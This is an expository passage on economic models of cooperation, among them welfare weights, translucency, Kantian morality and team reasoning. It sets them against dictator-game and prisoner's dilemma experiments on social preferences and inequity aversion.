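Capraro and Halpern change only one of the players' beliefs. Players in ordinary game theory are opaque, meaning that if one of them switches strategy, nobody else's choice changes. A translucent player who intends to cooperate thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other player might sense it and defect too.

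Let t be her believed chance of detection and p her believed chance that the other player will cooperate if he detects nothing. If she cooperates in the cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma, she expects pb − c. If she switches, the other player still cooperates only if he meant to and has not noticed, which has probability (1 − t)p, so she expects (1 − t)pb. Cooperating is at least as good when

t · p · b ≥ c.

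In the example game, with b = 15 and c = 5, a player cooperates only if t · p is at least 1/3. If she thinks the other player is 60 per cent likely to cooperate, t must be at least about 0.56. If t is 0, she defects, as in the standard theory.

In the public goods game, count contributions as a share of the endowment and suppose that each of the N − 1 others would detect a switch independently. Capraro and Halpern assume, for convenience, that a player expects each of the others to contribute either everything or nothing, although many people contribute half. A full contributor then expects γ[1 + p(N − 1)]. Once she departs from full contribution, she does best to keep everything, and she expects 1 + γ(1 − t)p(N − 1). Contributing is at least as good when

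t · p · γ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − γ.

These are the thresholds of the welfare-weight model with α replaced by t · p.

| Game | Cooperates with welfare weight α if | Cooperates when translucent if |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | α · b ≥ c | t · p · b ≥ c |
| Public goods | α · γ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − γ | t · p · γ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − γ |

The two models match because the games are symmetric. When a player with a welfare weight considers defecting, she multiplies the benefit b that the other person would lose by α. A translucent player multiplies the benefit b that she would lose herself by the probability t · p. The two benefits are equal because each player can do as much for the other as the other can do for her. If t · p varied across the population as α does, both models would predict the same cooperation rate in every cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma and every linear public goods game, and the same response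 to changes in b, c, γ and N. So cooperation in these two games cannot by itself show whether people care about total welfare or fear that others will detect their intention to defect.

Games with unequal payoffs could separate the welfare-weight model from the translucency model. Suppose cooperating costs each player 5 cents, and your cooperation brings the other player 15 cents while theirs brings you only 6. To cooperate, you need a welfare weight of at least 1/3 in the first model and a t · p of at least 5/6 in the second. Players' beliefs could also separate the models, because a translucent player cooperates only if she thinks the other player probably will. But a correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating would not settle the question, because many people may assume that strangers behave as they do.

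The direct evidence for translucency is thin. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more or drop less litter. People do seem to feel more visible than they are, but someone who feels watched may behave better out of shame, without expecting a partner to retaliate. Capraro and Halpern say that whether players believe they are translucent, and how large t is, still need to be studied. They accept that the belief is arguably out of place in an anonymous game played over computers.

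Experience may not correct this belief. A player can learn how often strangers cooperate and so form an accurate p. But t concerns what would happen if she switched, and someone who always cooperates never finds out. Capraro and Halpern use this to define a translucent equilibrium, in which everyone predicts the others' behaviour correctly and people still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

They also consider a second fear, that friends and acquaintances will hear of a defection and think worse of the player. This extends the idea to games in which nobody can respond, but it adds a loss from being observed, and a player who minds that loss no longer cares only about money. The first version keeps payoffs selfish and makes a sharper prediction, that a player who already knows the other's move will defect because they have nothing left to hide.

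In *Games With Tolerant Players*, Ghosh and Halpern (2017) also keep payoffs selfish, but their players accept any choice that falls short of the best one by no more than a personal tolerance. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma always earns a player c less than defecting, so she may cooperate if her tolerance is at least c, whatever the benefit b. In the public goods game, her tolerance must be at least 1 − γ, whatever the size of the group. Doubling every payoff doubles the tolerance needed to cooperate, whereas it changes nothing in the welfare-weight model. Enough tolerance permits cooperation but does not require it.

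### Acting as if the other player will do the same

Two people who face identical payoffs and reason equally well should reach the same answer. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, conclude that each should choose the strategy that pays best when both use it. In the example game, each player expects 5 + 10q cents if both cooperate with probability q, so both should always cooperate. If T is 50 cents and the other payoffs stay the same, the best common strategy is to cooperate two thirds of the time. Each player then expects about 18 cents, compared with 15 if both always cooperate, because a defector and a cooperator earn more in total than two cooperators.

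Most decision theorists reject this kind of argument. As Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, it treats a correlation as a cause. My decision to cooperate may be a sign that someone like me will cooperate, but it doesn't cause them to, so I still get a higher payoff by defecting.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *homo moralis* avoids the objection by making the idea a preference. Such a person maximises

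The player maximises (1 − κ) × (her payoff, given what the other player does) + κ × (her payoff if the other player did the same as she does).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she follows Sasidevan and Sinha's rule. The outlook is Kantian in that she asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Strictly, the model changes what she wants and not how she reasons, but unlike the welfare-weight model, it gives no value to anyone else's money.

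In the cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a Kantian player's payoff by c in the actual game but would earn her b − c if both players cooperated. She cooperates if κ(b − c) ≥ (1 − κ)c, or κ ≥ c/b. In the public goods game, she contributes if κγ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − γ. Both thresholds are again the same as for the welfare weight, so in these games a population of Kantians would also be indistinguishable from a population that cares about total welfare.

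The three models part once the payoffs no longer fit the cost-benefit form. With general payoffs a translucent player cooperates if

t · p · (T − P) ≥ p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S),

and for *homo moralis* the condition is that κ(R − P) is at least 1 − κ times the same right-hand side. The table gives the smallest α, t and κ at which a player cooperates in the example game and in the two variants from the discussion of greed and fear.

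| T, R, P, S (cents) | Player is sure the other will | Welfare weight α | Detection chance t | Degree of morality κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 5, 0 | cooperate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 20, 15, 5, 0 | defect | 1/3 | never cooperates | 1/3 |
| 20, 15, 10, 0 | cooperate | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 20, 15, 10, 0 | defect | 1 | never cooperates | 2/3 |
| 25, 15, 5, 0 | cooperate | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 25, 15, 5, 0 | defect | 1/4 | never cooperates | 1/3 |

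For people who are confident that the other player will cooperate, the welfare weight needed to cooperate doubles from 1/3 in the game with P = 10 to 2/3 in the game with T = 25, so fewer of them should cooperate in the second game. The required t and κ both stay at 1/2, so neither translucency nor Kantian morality predicts any change. These two models make different predictions for people who are sure the other player will defect, because a translucent player then has no cooperation left to lose.

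### Berge equilibrium

The mathematician Claude Berge proposed another solution concept in 1957, which *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) applies to social dilemmas. In a Berge equilibrium, no player could gain from a change in the *others'* choices, so everyone is already doing the best they can for everyone else. A Nash equilibrium concerns changes in a player's own choice. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector would always earn more if the defector cooperated.

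In two-player games, Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the game that results when the players swap payoffs. Each player therefore acts as though only the other's money mattered. This goes further than a welfare weight of 1 because players ignore the cost of cooperating. If cooperating cost 10 cents and gave the other player 1 cent, both cooperating would still be a Berge equilibrium, and each would end up 9 cents poorer. Zhukovskii and Chikrii's extra condition rules this out by requiring that no player get less than she could guarantee herself. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Berge equilibrium predicts full cooperation whatever the benefit and cost. To account for people who defect, or for cooperation that rises with the benefit, a researcher would have to add selfish players and some reason for their number to change with the benefit.

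Berge equilibrium also fails to single out an outcome in Hi-Lo, a much simpler game. Two players each choose High or Low. Both earn 2 if both choose High, both earn 1 if both choose Low, and they earn nothing if they differ. Both matched outcomes are Berge equilibria and Nash equilibria. Adding a welfare weight does not change this, because the players always earn the same amount and the weight only multiplies every payoff by the same factor. Yet nearly everyone chooses High. *Homo moralis* does too if κ is at least 1/2, even when she expects the other player to choose Low.

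### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed theories of team reasoning largely to explain why people choose High in Hi-Lo. An ordinary player asks what she should do, given what she expects of the other. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, she chooses High. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates if the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs and 2R exceeds T + S.

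The theories differ over what a team reasoner does when the other player may not be one. In Bacharach's version, as Gold (2014) sets it out in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, each player has a probability ω of seeing the game as a problem for "us". Those who do choose the joint plan with the highest expected payoff for the group, knowing that the other player may be reasoning alone and will then defect. Write u_C, u_F and u_D for the group's payoff when both cooperate, when only one does, and when neither does. A plan for both to cooperate is worth

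ω²u_C + 2ω(1 − ω)u_F + (1 − ω)²u_D,

and a plan for both to defect is worth u_D. If the payoffs are 20, 15, 12 and 0 cents and the group counts its total, then u_C is 30, u_F is 20 and u_D is 24, and team reasoners cooperate if ω is at least 4/7. In a cost-benefit game one-sided cooperation always adds b − c to the total, so they cooperate at any ω, even at the risk of being the only one.

The predicted cooperation rate in cost-benefit games is therefore ω, and it stays constant as the benefit rises. A population in which some people have a welfare weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 would behave the same way. The rate can vary with the payoffs only if they affect how many people think in terms of "us". Bacharach expected people to do so more often when a game offers a common gain, but he treated this as a hypothesis to test and gave no formula for it.

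Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if they have reason to believe that the others are also reasoning as a team, perhaps because of a public announcement or an established convention. The plan must also benefit every member, so the group's objective cannot simply be the sum of payoffs. A large gain for one player never justifies leaving the other worse off than under mutual defection. Two strangers who meet once and have no reason to believe that the other is reasoning as a team will defect. Many strangers do cooperate in one-off meetings, and Sugden's version can explain this only by supposing that they already have that belief when they meet.

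Gold and Colman argue that a weight on the other player's payoff falls short in the prisoner's dilemma, as it does in Hi-Lo, because it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium without removing mutual defection. This is true when fear is large enough relative to greed, as in the game with P = 10, but not in their own example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a player puts a weight of one half on each payoff, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2.5 against a cooperator, while against a defector cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1. Cooperating is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

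Theorists still disagree about whether team reasoning differs in kind from a change in preferences. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, argues that it can be viewed as a particular type of payoff transformation. Colman (2024) replies in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* that Duijf's version reproduces the choices but leaves out the switch from "I" to "we". He adds that a simple transformation can reproduce the predictions of any theory that predicts definite choices. One such transformation gives every player a utility of 1 if everyone makes the predicted choices and 0 otherwise. It fits the game it was built for but doesn't predict choices in other games.

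## Choosing how to divide money when nobody can respond

A translucent player cooperates because the other player might respond to a defection. That reason disappears when the other player has no choice to make, as in a *dictator game*, where one person decides how to divide money between herself and someone else. A dictator who wants only money takes the option that pays her most, whatever she believes about other people. If she gives money up, she probably cares about what the other person gets, and the sacrifices she accepts and refuses show whether she cares about the total payoff or about equality. Dictator games can therefore test the first two premises of the welfare-weight model without the influence of strategy.

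### Helping from ahead and from behind

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. The participants made 1,697 decisions in total, and each was paid for one or two decisions drawn at random. A hundred units of laboratory money were worth a dollar in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona. The games included seven two-person dictator games with two options each. In the table, the first number in each pair is the other person's payoff and the second is the chooser's.

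| Less generous option | More generous option | Threshold weight α | Chose the more generous option | Choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (800, 200) | none needed | 100% | 36, Berkeley |
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 0 | 69% | 26, Berkeley |
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 0.07 | 48% | 48, Barcelona |
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 0.07 | 50% | 32, Berkeley |
| (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 0.25 | 33% | 36, Barcelona |
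| (200, 700) | (600, 600) | 0.25 | 73% | 22, Berkeley |
| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 1 | 22% | 32, Berkeley |

The choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375), where the chooser receives the second amount, distinguishes concern for the total from concern for equality. Choosing (750, 375) raises the total from 800 to 1,125, but it costs the chooser 25 units and leaves her 375 behind the other person instead of equal. Someone who wanted only money for herself, or mainly wanted equal payoffs, would choose (400, 400). About half the choosers, 39 out of 80, chose (750, 375).

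Other rows do not fit a constant welfare weight. In two of the games, the chooser can pay 100 to give the other person 400, so the threshold is 0.25 in both and the same share should pay. But 33 per cent paid when doing so left them 200 behind the other person, and 73 per cent paid when it left the two level. One game ran in Barcelona and the other in Berkeley, so differences between the students may explain part of the gap. Within Berkeley, though, more people paid 100 to reach (600, 600) than paid 25 to reach (750, 375), although anyone whose weight is high enough for the first sacrifice should also make the second. With so few choosers, a reversal this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

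In the last game, an equal split costs the chooser exactly what the other person gains, so the total stays at 800. Under the model, someone who puts a weight below 1 on total welfare would keep everything, but 22 per cent split the money.

### Inequity aversion

The main rival to a concern for the total is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known formula for it in 1999. As Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, present it, player i maximises

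Uᵢ = πᵢ − eᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − gᵢ × (average amount by which i is ahead of others).

Both averages run over all N − 1 other players, and anyone who is not ahead (or behind) counts as zero. The number e measures how much a person minds being behind, and g how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and that g lies between 0 and 1. (They call the two numbers α and β.)

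A person choosing between (200, 700) and (600, 600) values the first at 700 − 500g and the second at 600, so she gives up 100 for equality if g is at least 0.2. In the example prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, she cooperates with a cooperator if g is at least 1/4 and never cooperates with a defector. The formula cannot explain why anyone chose (750, 375), worth 375 − 375e, over (400, 400), worth 400. It also cannot explain why a third of choosers preferred (700, 500) to (300, 600), because that requires 300g − 200e to be at least 100, which is impossible if e is at least as large as g and g is below 1.

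Both motives are special cases of Charness and Rabin's two-person formula, which weights the other person's payoff by ρ when the chooser is ahead and by σ when she is behind. For two people, Fehr and Schmidt's g is the same as ρ, and their e is −σ. The theories differ mainly in σ. Under inequity aversion, σ is negative, because someone who is behind would like the other person to have less. Under a constant welfare weight, σ is positive and equal to ρ. Under what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences, σ lies between 0 and ρ, so people want everyone to have more but care most about whoever has least.

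Charness and Rabin counted how many of the 232 dictator choices were consistent with each theory. They then repeated the count for each theory using only the choices where it permits just one of the two options.

| Theory | Weights | Choices it can accommodate | Correct where it permits one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | ρ = σ = 0 | 68% | 132 of 206 (64%) |
| Competitiveness (wanting to be ahead) | both negative | 60% | 104 of 196 (53%) |
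| Inequity aversion | σ negative, ρ positive | 75% | 49 of 106 (46%) |
| Social welfare | both positive, σ at most ρ | 97% | 54 of 62 (87%) |

The 97 per cent overstates the support for social-welfare preferences, which with suitable weights permit either choice in five of the seven games. The 87 per cent comes from only two games. In one, all 36 choosers preferred (800, 200) to (0, 0), as selfish people would too. In the other, 18 of 26 gave the other person an extra 350 at no cost to themselves. The 46 per cent for inequity aversion is more informative. It covers the three games in which the generous option leaves the chooser with less than the other person instead of the same amount, and more than half the choosers took that option. The dictator games are therefore stronger evidence against inequity aversion as a general account than for Charness and Rabin's alternative.

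### The estimated weights

To estimate the weights, Charness and Rabin used all 903 decisions by the person who chose last, including those in games where the other person had already made a move. They assumed that everyone has the same weights but makes mistakes, and that mistakes are rarer the more money they lose. If ρ and σ have to be equal, the best estimate for both is 0.21, which corresponds to a welfare weight α of about 0.27. If they can differ, ρ is 0.42 and σ is −0.01, not distinguishable from zero. In terms of α, the average person would give up as much as 73 cents to bring someone poorer a dollar, and nothing to bring someone richer a dollar.

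The second version fits far better. The log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is −593 for self-interest, −575 for a single weight and −528 for two weights, where numbers closer to zero are better. Allowing a concern for others improves the fit by about 19 points, and letting that concern depend on who is ahead improves it by another 47.

This is a serious problem for a constant α, which is the same whoever is richer. The estimate of 0.27 is a compromise, too low for people who are ahead and too high for people who are behind. In Charness and Rabin's fuller formula, the ratio of σ to ρ equals 1 − δ, where δ is the share of a person's concern for others that goes to the worst-off player rather than to the total. If σ is zero, δ is 1, so on this estimate the average person cares about the worst-off player and not about the total.

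That is hard to reconcile with the half of choosers who gave up 25 so that a richer person would get 350 more. The discrepancy arises partly because the statistical model treats many small sacrifices as errors. With the estimated weights and error rate, it predicts that about 40 per cent of people would choose (750, 375) although they slightly prefer (400, 400). We cannot tell from the estimates whether those choosers made mistakes or whether many of them have a small positive σ that spiteful people cancel out in the average.

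The answer is clearer in three-person games, where the chooser can divide money between two other people without affecting her own payoff. Of 24 choosers, 54 per cent preferred giving the others 750 and 375 to giving them 400 each, although this left the poorer person with slightly less. Only 18 per cent of 22 choosers preferred 1,200 and 0 to 400 each. People gave weight to both the total and the lowest payoff, but most would not leave someone with nothing to raise the total by half.

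In another three-person game, choosers could take 600 for themselves and leave the others with 900 and 300, or take 575 and give each of the others 575. Of the 24 choosers, 54 per cent chose the equal split. This lowered their own payoff by 25 units and the others' combined payoff from 1,200 to 1,150, so the choice is inconsistent with any positive α.

The weights also depended on how the other person had behaved. In some games, the first player could either settle for 550 each or let the second player choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375). Letting the second player choose was a selfish gamble, since the first player could gain only at the second player's expense. After this move, the share who chose (750, 375) fell from 48 to 7 per cent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 per cent in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this *concern withdrawal*, and estimate that bad behaviour lowers the weight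 on the other person by about 0.11. Kind first moves did not make second players more generous in the same choice, as only 38 or 39 per cent helped after one. A weight measured in a dictator game may therefore not hold once players can treat each other well or badly.

### Changing the price of generosity

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the cost of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide 40 to 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger. A token was worth one to four points if the student kept it and one to four points if the student gave it away, and each point was worth 10 cents. Each student made eight or eleven such decisions, and the experimenters paid out on one.

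The threshold weight in this experiment is a token's value to the giver divided by its value to the receiver. A person with a fixed α should pass every token when that ratio is below α and none when it is above. Average giving moved in the predicted direction. Students with 40 tokens passed 14.8 on average when each token was worth four times as much to the receiver as to themselves, and 3.4 when it was worth four times as much to themselves as to the receiver.

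The budgets overlapped, so a person without stable preferences would often contradict herself, for example by choosing one division when a second was available and later choosing the second when the first was available and cheaper. Someone choosing at random would have had about a 78 per cent chance of contradicting herself over the eight decisions. Only three of the 176 students contradicted themselves more than trivially. People's generosity is therefore consistent enough to describe with a utility function, as the fourth premise of the welfare-weight model requires.

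The students did not share one utility function. Forty of them (23 per cent) always kept everything. Twenty-five (14 per cent) always gave both people the same payoff, and eleven (6 per cent) gave each token to whoever would get more from it, as a person with an α of 1 would. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these patterns. Including these rough matches, 47 per cent were selfish, 30 per cent were egalitarian and 22 per cent were concerned with the total. The 22 per cent figure probably understates how many people care a little about the total. A student with an α of 0.4 would give away everything when each point for the other person cost a third of a point, but nothing when it cost half a point, and so would look mostly selfish.

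Some participants also wanted others to have less. In the final session, each student and another person received fixed, often unequal, numbers of points, and the student chose how much each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Of these students, 23 per cent sometimes chose less than 10 cents, which reduced both people's earnings.

### The dispute over efficiency and equality

Engelmann and Strobel ran experiments at Humboldt University in Berlin that tested several motives against one another. Each participant, a student in an introductory economics course, chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. In most games, the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three divisions, so anyone with a positive α, however small, should choose the largest total. The table shows four of these games, with 30 choosers each. Payoffs are in German marks, and the chooser's is the middle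 number.

| Chooser's position | Largest total | Middle option | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest of the three | (14, 4, 5): 60% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (8, 4, 7): 33% |
| Richest of the three | (11, 12, 2): 27% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (5, 12, 4): 53% |
| In the middle, total against lowest payoff | (21, 9, 3): 40% | (17, 9, 4): 23% | (13, 9, 5): 37% |
| In the middle, largest total best for both others | (16, 8, 5): 70% | (13, 8, 3): 27% | (10, 8, 1): 3% |

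People chose the largest total most often when it also gave the poorest person the most. In a version of the last game, 77 per cent of choosers picked the largest total even though it gave them 7 marks instead of 9. When the largest total left the poorest person with 2 marks instead of 4, only 27 per cent chose it. A constant α cannot produce that pattern, but a mixture of concern for the total and concern for the worst-off person can. In Engelmann and Strobel's statistical analysis of all their games, both concerns influenced choices, and adding inequity aversion explained almost nothing more.

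Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the result depended on who the participants were. Economics students choose their subject, and in their first semester they learn that a larger total is desirable. The researchers repeated the first and third games in the table with economics and business students and with people from other fields. In the first game, where the chooser is the poorest, the results were:

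| Participants | Number | Largest total | Smallest total, most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Students of other subjects, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

Across all their data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal division, and women were about 10 points more likely to choose it than men. Political attitudes made no difference. The bank employees, who had not been to university, chose much as the law and medical students did. The experiments do not show whether studying economics changes people or attracts people who already care about the total, but either way, economics students' choices are a poor guide to other people's. Andreoni and Miller's participants were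 also economics students, so the 22 per cent they found to be concerned with the total may be higher than the share in the wider population.

Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical analysis. Any three of its four variables (the chooser's own payoff, the total and the two inequality measures) determine the fourth, so the researcher has to leave one out. The economist Mathias Erlei re-ran the analysis and found that the result depends on which one is left out. Omitting the chooser's own payoff makes inequality look unimportant, and omitting the measure of how far the chooser is ahead makes the total look unimportant.

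Their evidence for equality is also weak in one respect, because a wish for others to have less could explain the same choices. They call the game with the poorest chooser a clean test of inequity aversion against a concern for the total, since the lowest payoff is 4 marks in every option. But choosing (8, 4, 7) over (14, 4, 5) takes 6 marks from one richer person and gives 2 to another. As Engelmann and Strobel point out, this fits both motives. The replies therefore show that many non-economists reject the largest total, but not that all of them do so for the sake of equality.

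Both sides doubt that results from dictator games carry over to games in which people interact. Fehr and colleagues argue that players who can affect one another tend to see each other as opponents, so concern for the total payoff is likely to matter less in those games. Engelmann and Strobel found no persuasive evidence either way, but note that if motives change with the setting, it is a mistake to test a theory of preferences in one kind of game to explain behaviour in another. The third premise of the welfare-weight model, that weights carry over from one game to another, depends on whether motives change in this way.

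### How many people have which preferences

The average weight in a group may not describe anyone in it. If nine people in ten are mildly generous and one is spiteful, the average person looks generous, but the group still contains someone who harms others. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, therefore used their data to determine how many kinds of people there were. They asked students in Zurich to make 117 choices between two divisions of money, and to make the same choices again three months later. The analysis covers the 160 who took part both times and chose consistently. The researchers used a statistical method called a finite mixture model to sort these students into groups with similar weights, without defining the groups in advance.

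Three groups emerged. The weights in the table are on the α scale, so someone with a weight of 0.86 would give up 86 cents to bring the other person a dollar.

| Group | Share | α when ahead | α when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | about 0 | negative |

No group was purely selfish, and simulations showed that the method would have detected a selfish group. In all three groups, people gave more weight to someone poorer than to someone richer, so Bruhin and colleagues confirm the main objection to a constant α. But nine people in ten gave positive weight to someone ahead of them, which inequity aversion rules out. The groups were stable over the three months. Their weights predicted how individuals would behave in other games almost as well as weights estimated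 separately for each person, which is good evidence that weights carry over from one game to another. However, the third group's weights implied that its members would never repay another player's trust, and they did so when it was fairly cheap.

With these weights, the moderately altruistic group and the group averse to being behind would always defect in a prisoner's dilemma where the benefit is three times the cost. The strongly altruistic group would defect against a known defector, because cooperating would put them behind, where their weight is only 0.19, but would cooperate if they thought the other player at least 30 per cent likely to cooperate. The predicted cooperation rate is therefore about 40 per cent, and the rate in Barcelo and Capraro's game with that ratio was 41 per cent. The participants in the two studies were very different, so the match may be partly luck.

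Students may also differ from the general population in how much they care about equality. In a 2017 study by Kerschbamer and Muller, cited by Bruhin and colleagues, about two thirds of 3,500 people in a German internet panel disliked both being ahead and being behind. Bruhin and colleagues found no such group in their own student sample. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, found inequality-averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish types in each of four data sets. The types were stable over time and predicted new choices much better than treating everyone as one average person did. The selfish type may not conflict with the earlier finding that nobody was purely selfish, since someone who will give up at most 15 cents for another person to get a dollar behaves selfishly in most experiments.

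### When the same payoffs lead to different choices

The welfare-weight model cannot explain why anyone would rather give a stranger a sum of money than keep it, and the other formulas do little better. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, keeping 10 cents is worth 10 − 10g and giving them away is worth −10e, so nobody whose g is below 1 would give them away. With Charness and Rabin's two weights, a person gives the money away only if ρ and σ add up to more than 1, but for the strongly altruistic group in Zurich the sum is about 0.62.

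A formula based on payoffs could still allow such a gift if it gave others more weight than oneself, but no such formula can explain why people choose differently when the payoffs stay the same. In one of Charness and Rabin's dictator games, 22 per cent of choosers picked (400, 400) over (0, 800), where the second amount goes to the chooser. In another version, the first player could either accept (0, 800) or let the second player make that same choice. Letting the second player choose was the obvious move and showed no kindness, yet 56 per cent of second players then split the money equally. Charness and Rabin suggest that the first player had in effect objected to receiving nothing, which made taking everything harder to justify, but they find this explanation weak and call the result puzzling.

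Andreoni and Miller note that the level of anonymity, the other person's sex and the framing of the decision all affect choices. They leave to later work the question of whether preferences stay orderly within each setting and shift predictably between settings. A direct test of wording would offer people the same choice between an equal division and a larger total under two sets of labels, one presenting the equal division as morally right and the other presenting the larger total that way. Any formula based only on payoffs predicts the same choices under both. If people followed the labels instead, that would support Capraro and Perc's view that unselfish people are trying to do what they think is right.

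## One-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game for testing whether people still care about total welfare when both players have a choice. Dictator games cannot test this because only one player chooses. The pure self-interest model predicts no cooperation, whatever the payoffs. The welfare-weight model and Capraro's cooperative equilibrium both predict more cooperation as the benefit grows relative to the cost, but the cooperative equilibrium predicts none until the benefit is more than twice the cost.

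### Raising the benefit

Capraro and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, 10 cents each. Each worker chose how many cents to transfer to a partner, and the researchers multiplied the transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. The multiplier is the ratio of the partner's benefit to the giver's cost. Each worker made one choice at one ratio. The researchers excluded 140 people who did not answer every question about the payoffs correctly, which left 308 players.

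Across all the ratios, 52 per cent transferred everything, 22 per cent transferred nothing, 19 per cent transferred exactly half and 6 per cent chose another amount. The same three peaks appeared at every ratio, but at higher ratios more people gave everything and fewer gave nothing. The table compares the rates implied by the researchers' regressions with the models' predictions.

| Ratio b/c | Players | Threshold weight | Gave nothing | Gave everything | Average share given | Cooperative equilibrium |
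|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 0.50 | 29% | 45% | 58% | 0% |
| 3 | 56 | 0.33 | 26% | 47% | 61% | 50% |
| 4 | 60 | 0.25 | 24% | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| 5 | 61 | 0.20 | 21% | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.10 | 12% | 65% | 77% | 89% |

Capraro and Halpern give the observed rate at a ratio of 10 as close to 80 per cent.

Giving rises with the ratio, as the welfare-weight model predicts but the pure self-interest model does not. The cooperative equilibrium also predicts a rise, but a much steeper one, and its prediction is far off at a ratio of 2, where players gave more than half their money on average. Under the welfare-weight model, the slow rise means that only about a fifth of these players had weights between 0.1 and 0.5, while nearly half had weights above 0.5. These players were more generous than those in the dictator games, where Charness and Rabin's single estimate of the weight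 was about 0.27.

The people who gave half are a bigger problem, because in the model only a player exactly at the threshold would do so. Their share did not change detectably with the ratio, so a fifth of the population would need a weight of exactly 0.5, another fifth a weight of exactly 0.33, and so on down to 0.1. If extra money matters less and less, the model allows partial giving, but it would also lead people to give 3, 4, 6 or 7 cents, and larger amounts at higher ratios, and hardly anyone chose such amounts.

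After the game, the researchers asked players to explain their choices. Among those who gave half, 24 per cent said they wanted to be fair, 22 per cent were unsure of their partner and hedged, 16 per cent wanted a compromise between generosity and self-interest, and 15 per cent expected their partner to give half. Giving half does not always produce equal payoffs. At a ratio of 3, a player who transfers 5 cents to someone who transfers nothing ends up with 5 cents, and the other player with 25. Capraro and colleagues conclude that these people care about others but apply a rule of thumb instead of working out the payoffs.

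They also interpret the rise with b/c as a sign that people either care about the total or expect others to, reasoning that people who dislike inequality mainly want to match their partner. But inequity aversion can produce the same rise. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who expects her partner to cooperate will also cooperate if g, her dislike of being ahead, is at least c/(b + c). That threshold falls from 1/3 when b/c is 2 to 1/11 when it is 10. Games with equal payoffs for mutual cooperation therefore cannot easily separate the two motives.

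The same players then divided another 10 cents with a new person in a dictator game, without a multiplier. Giving in the two games was strongly correlated (r = 0.56), and nearly everyone who gave in the dictator game had also given in the prisoner's dilemma, though the reverse was not true. Players with fixed welfare weights would behave this way, because giving a cent that is worth only a cent to the other person requires a weight of 1. However, the dictator game came straight after the prisoner's dilemma, so some players may have wanted to be consistent.

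### Two games with published predictions

Capraro tested his cooperative equilibrium on two games from earlier experiments. Dreber and colleagues ran the first with Mechanical Turk workers and described it in two ways. Horton and colleagues ran the second in a laboratory, then repeated it online for one tenth of the stakes. The table compares all four results with both models' predictions. Its last column is based on the assumption that welfare weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

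| T, R, P, S | Threshold weight | Observed cooperation | Cooperative equilibrium | Evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 5, 0 | 1/3 | 58% and 65% (two descriptions) | 50% | 67% |
| 10, 7, 3, 0 | 3/7 | 37% (laboratory), 47% (online) | 25% | 57% |

The game with the lower threshold had more cooperation, as both models predict. The cooperative equilibrium predicts too little cooperation in all four cases, by 8 to 22 percentage points, and the model with evenly spread weights predicts too much, by 2 to 20. The even spread is only an illustration, and a researcher could choose a distribution of weights that fits better.

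Neither model explains the gap between the two descriptions, since the payoffs were identical. Cooperation ranged from 41 to 65 per cent across three runs with the same threshold in the same labour market, including Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma. The welfare-weight model can predict how cooperation changes when an experimenter changes only the payoffs, but it cannot predict the level of cooperation from the payoffs alone.

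### Changing one payoff at a time

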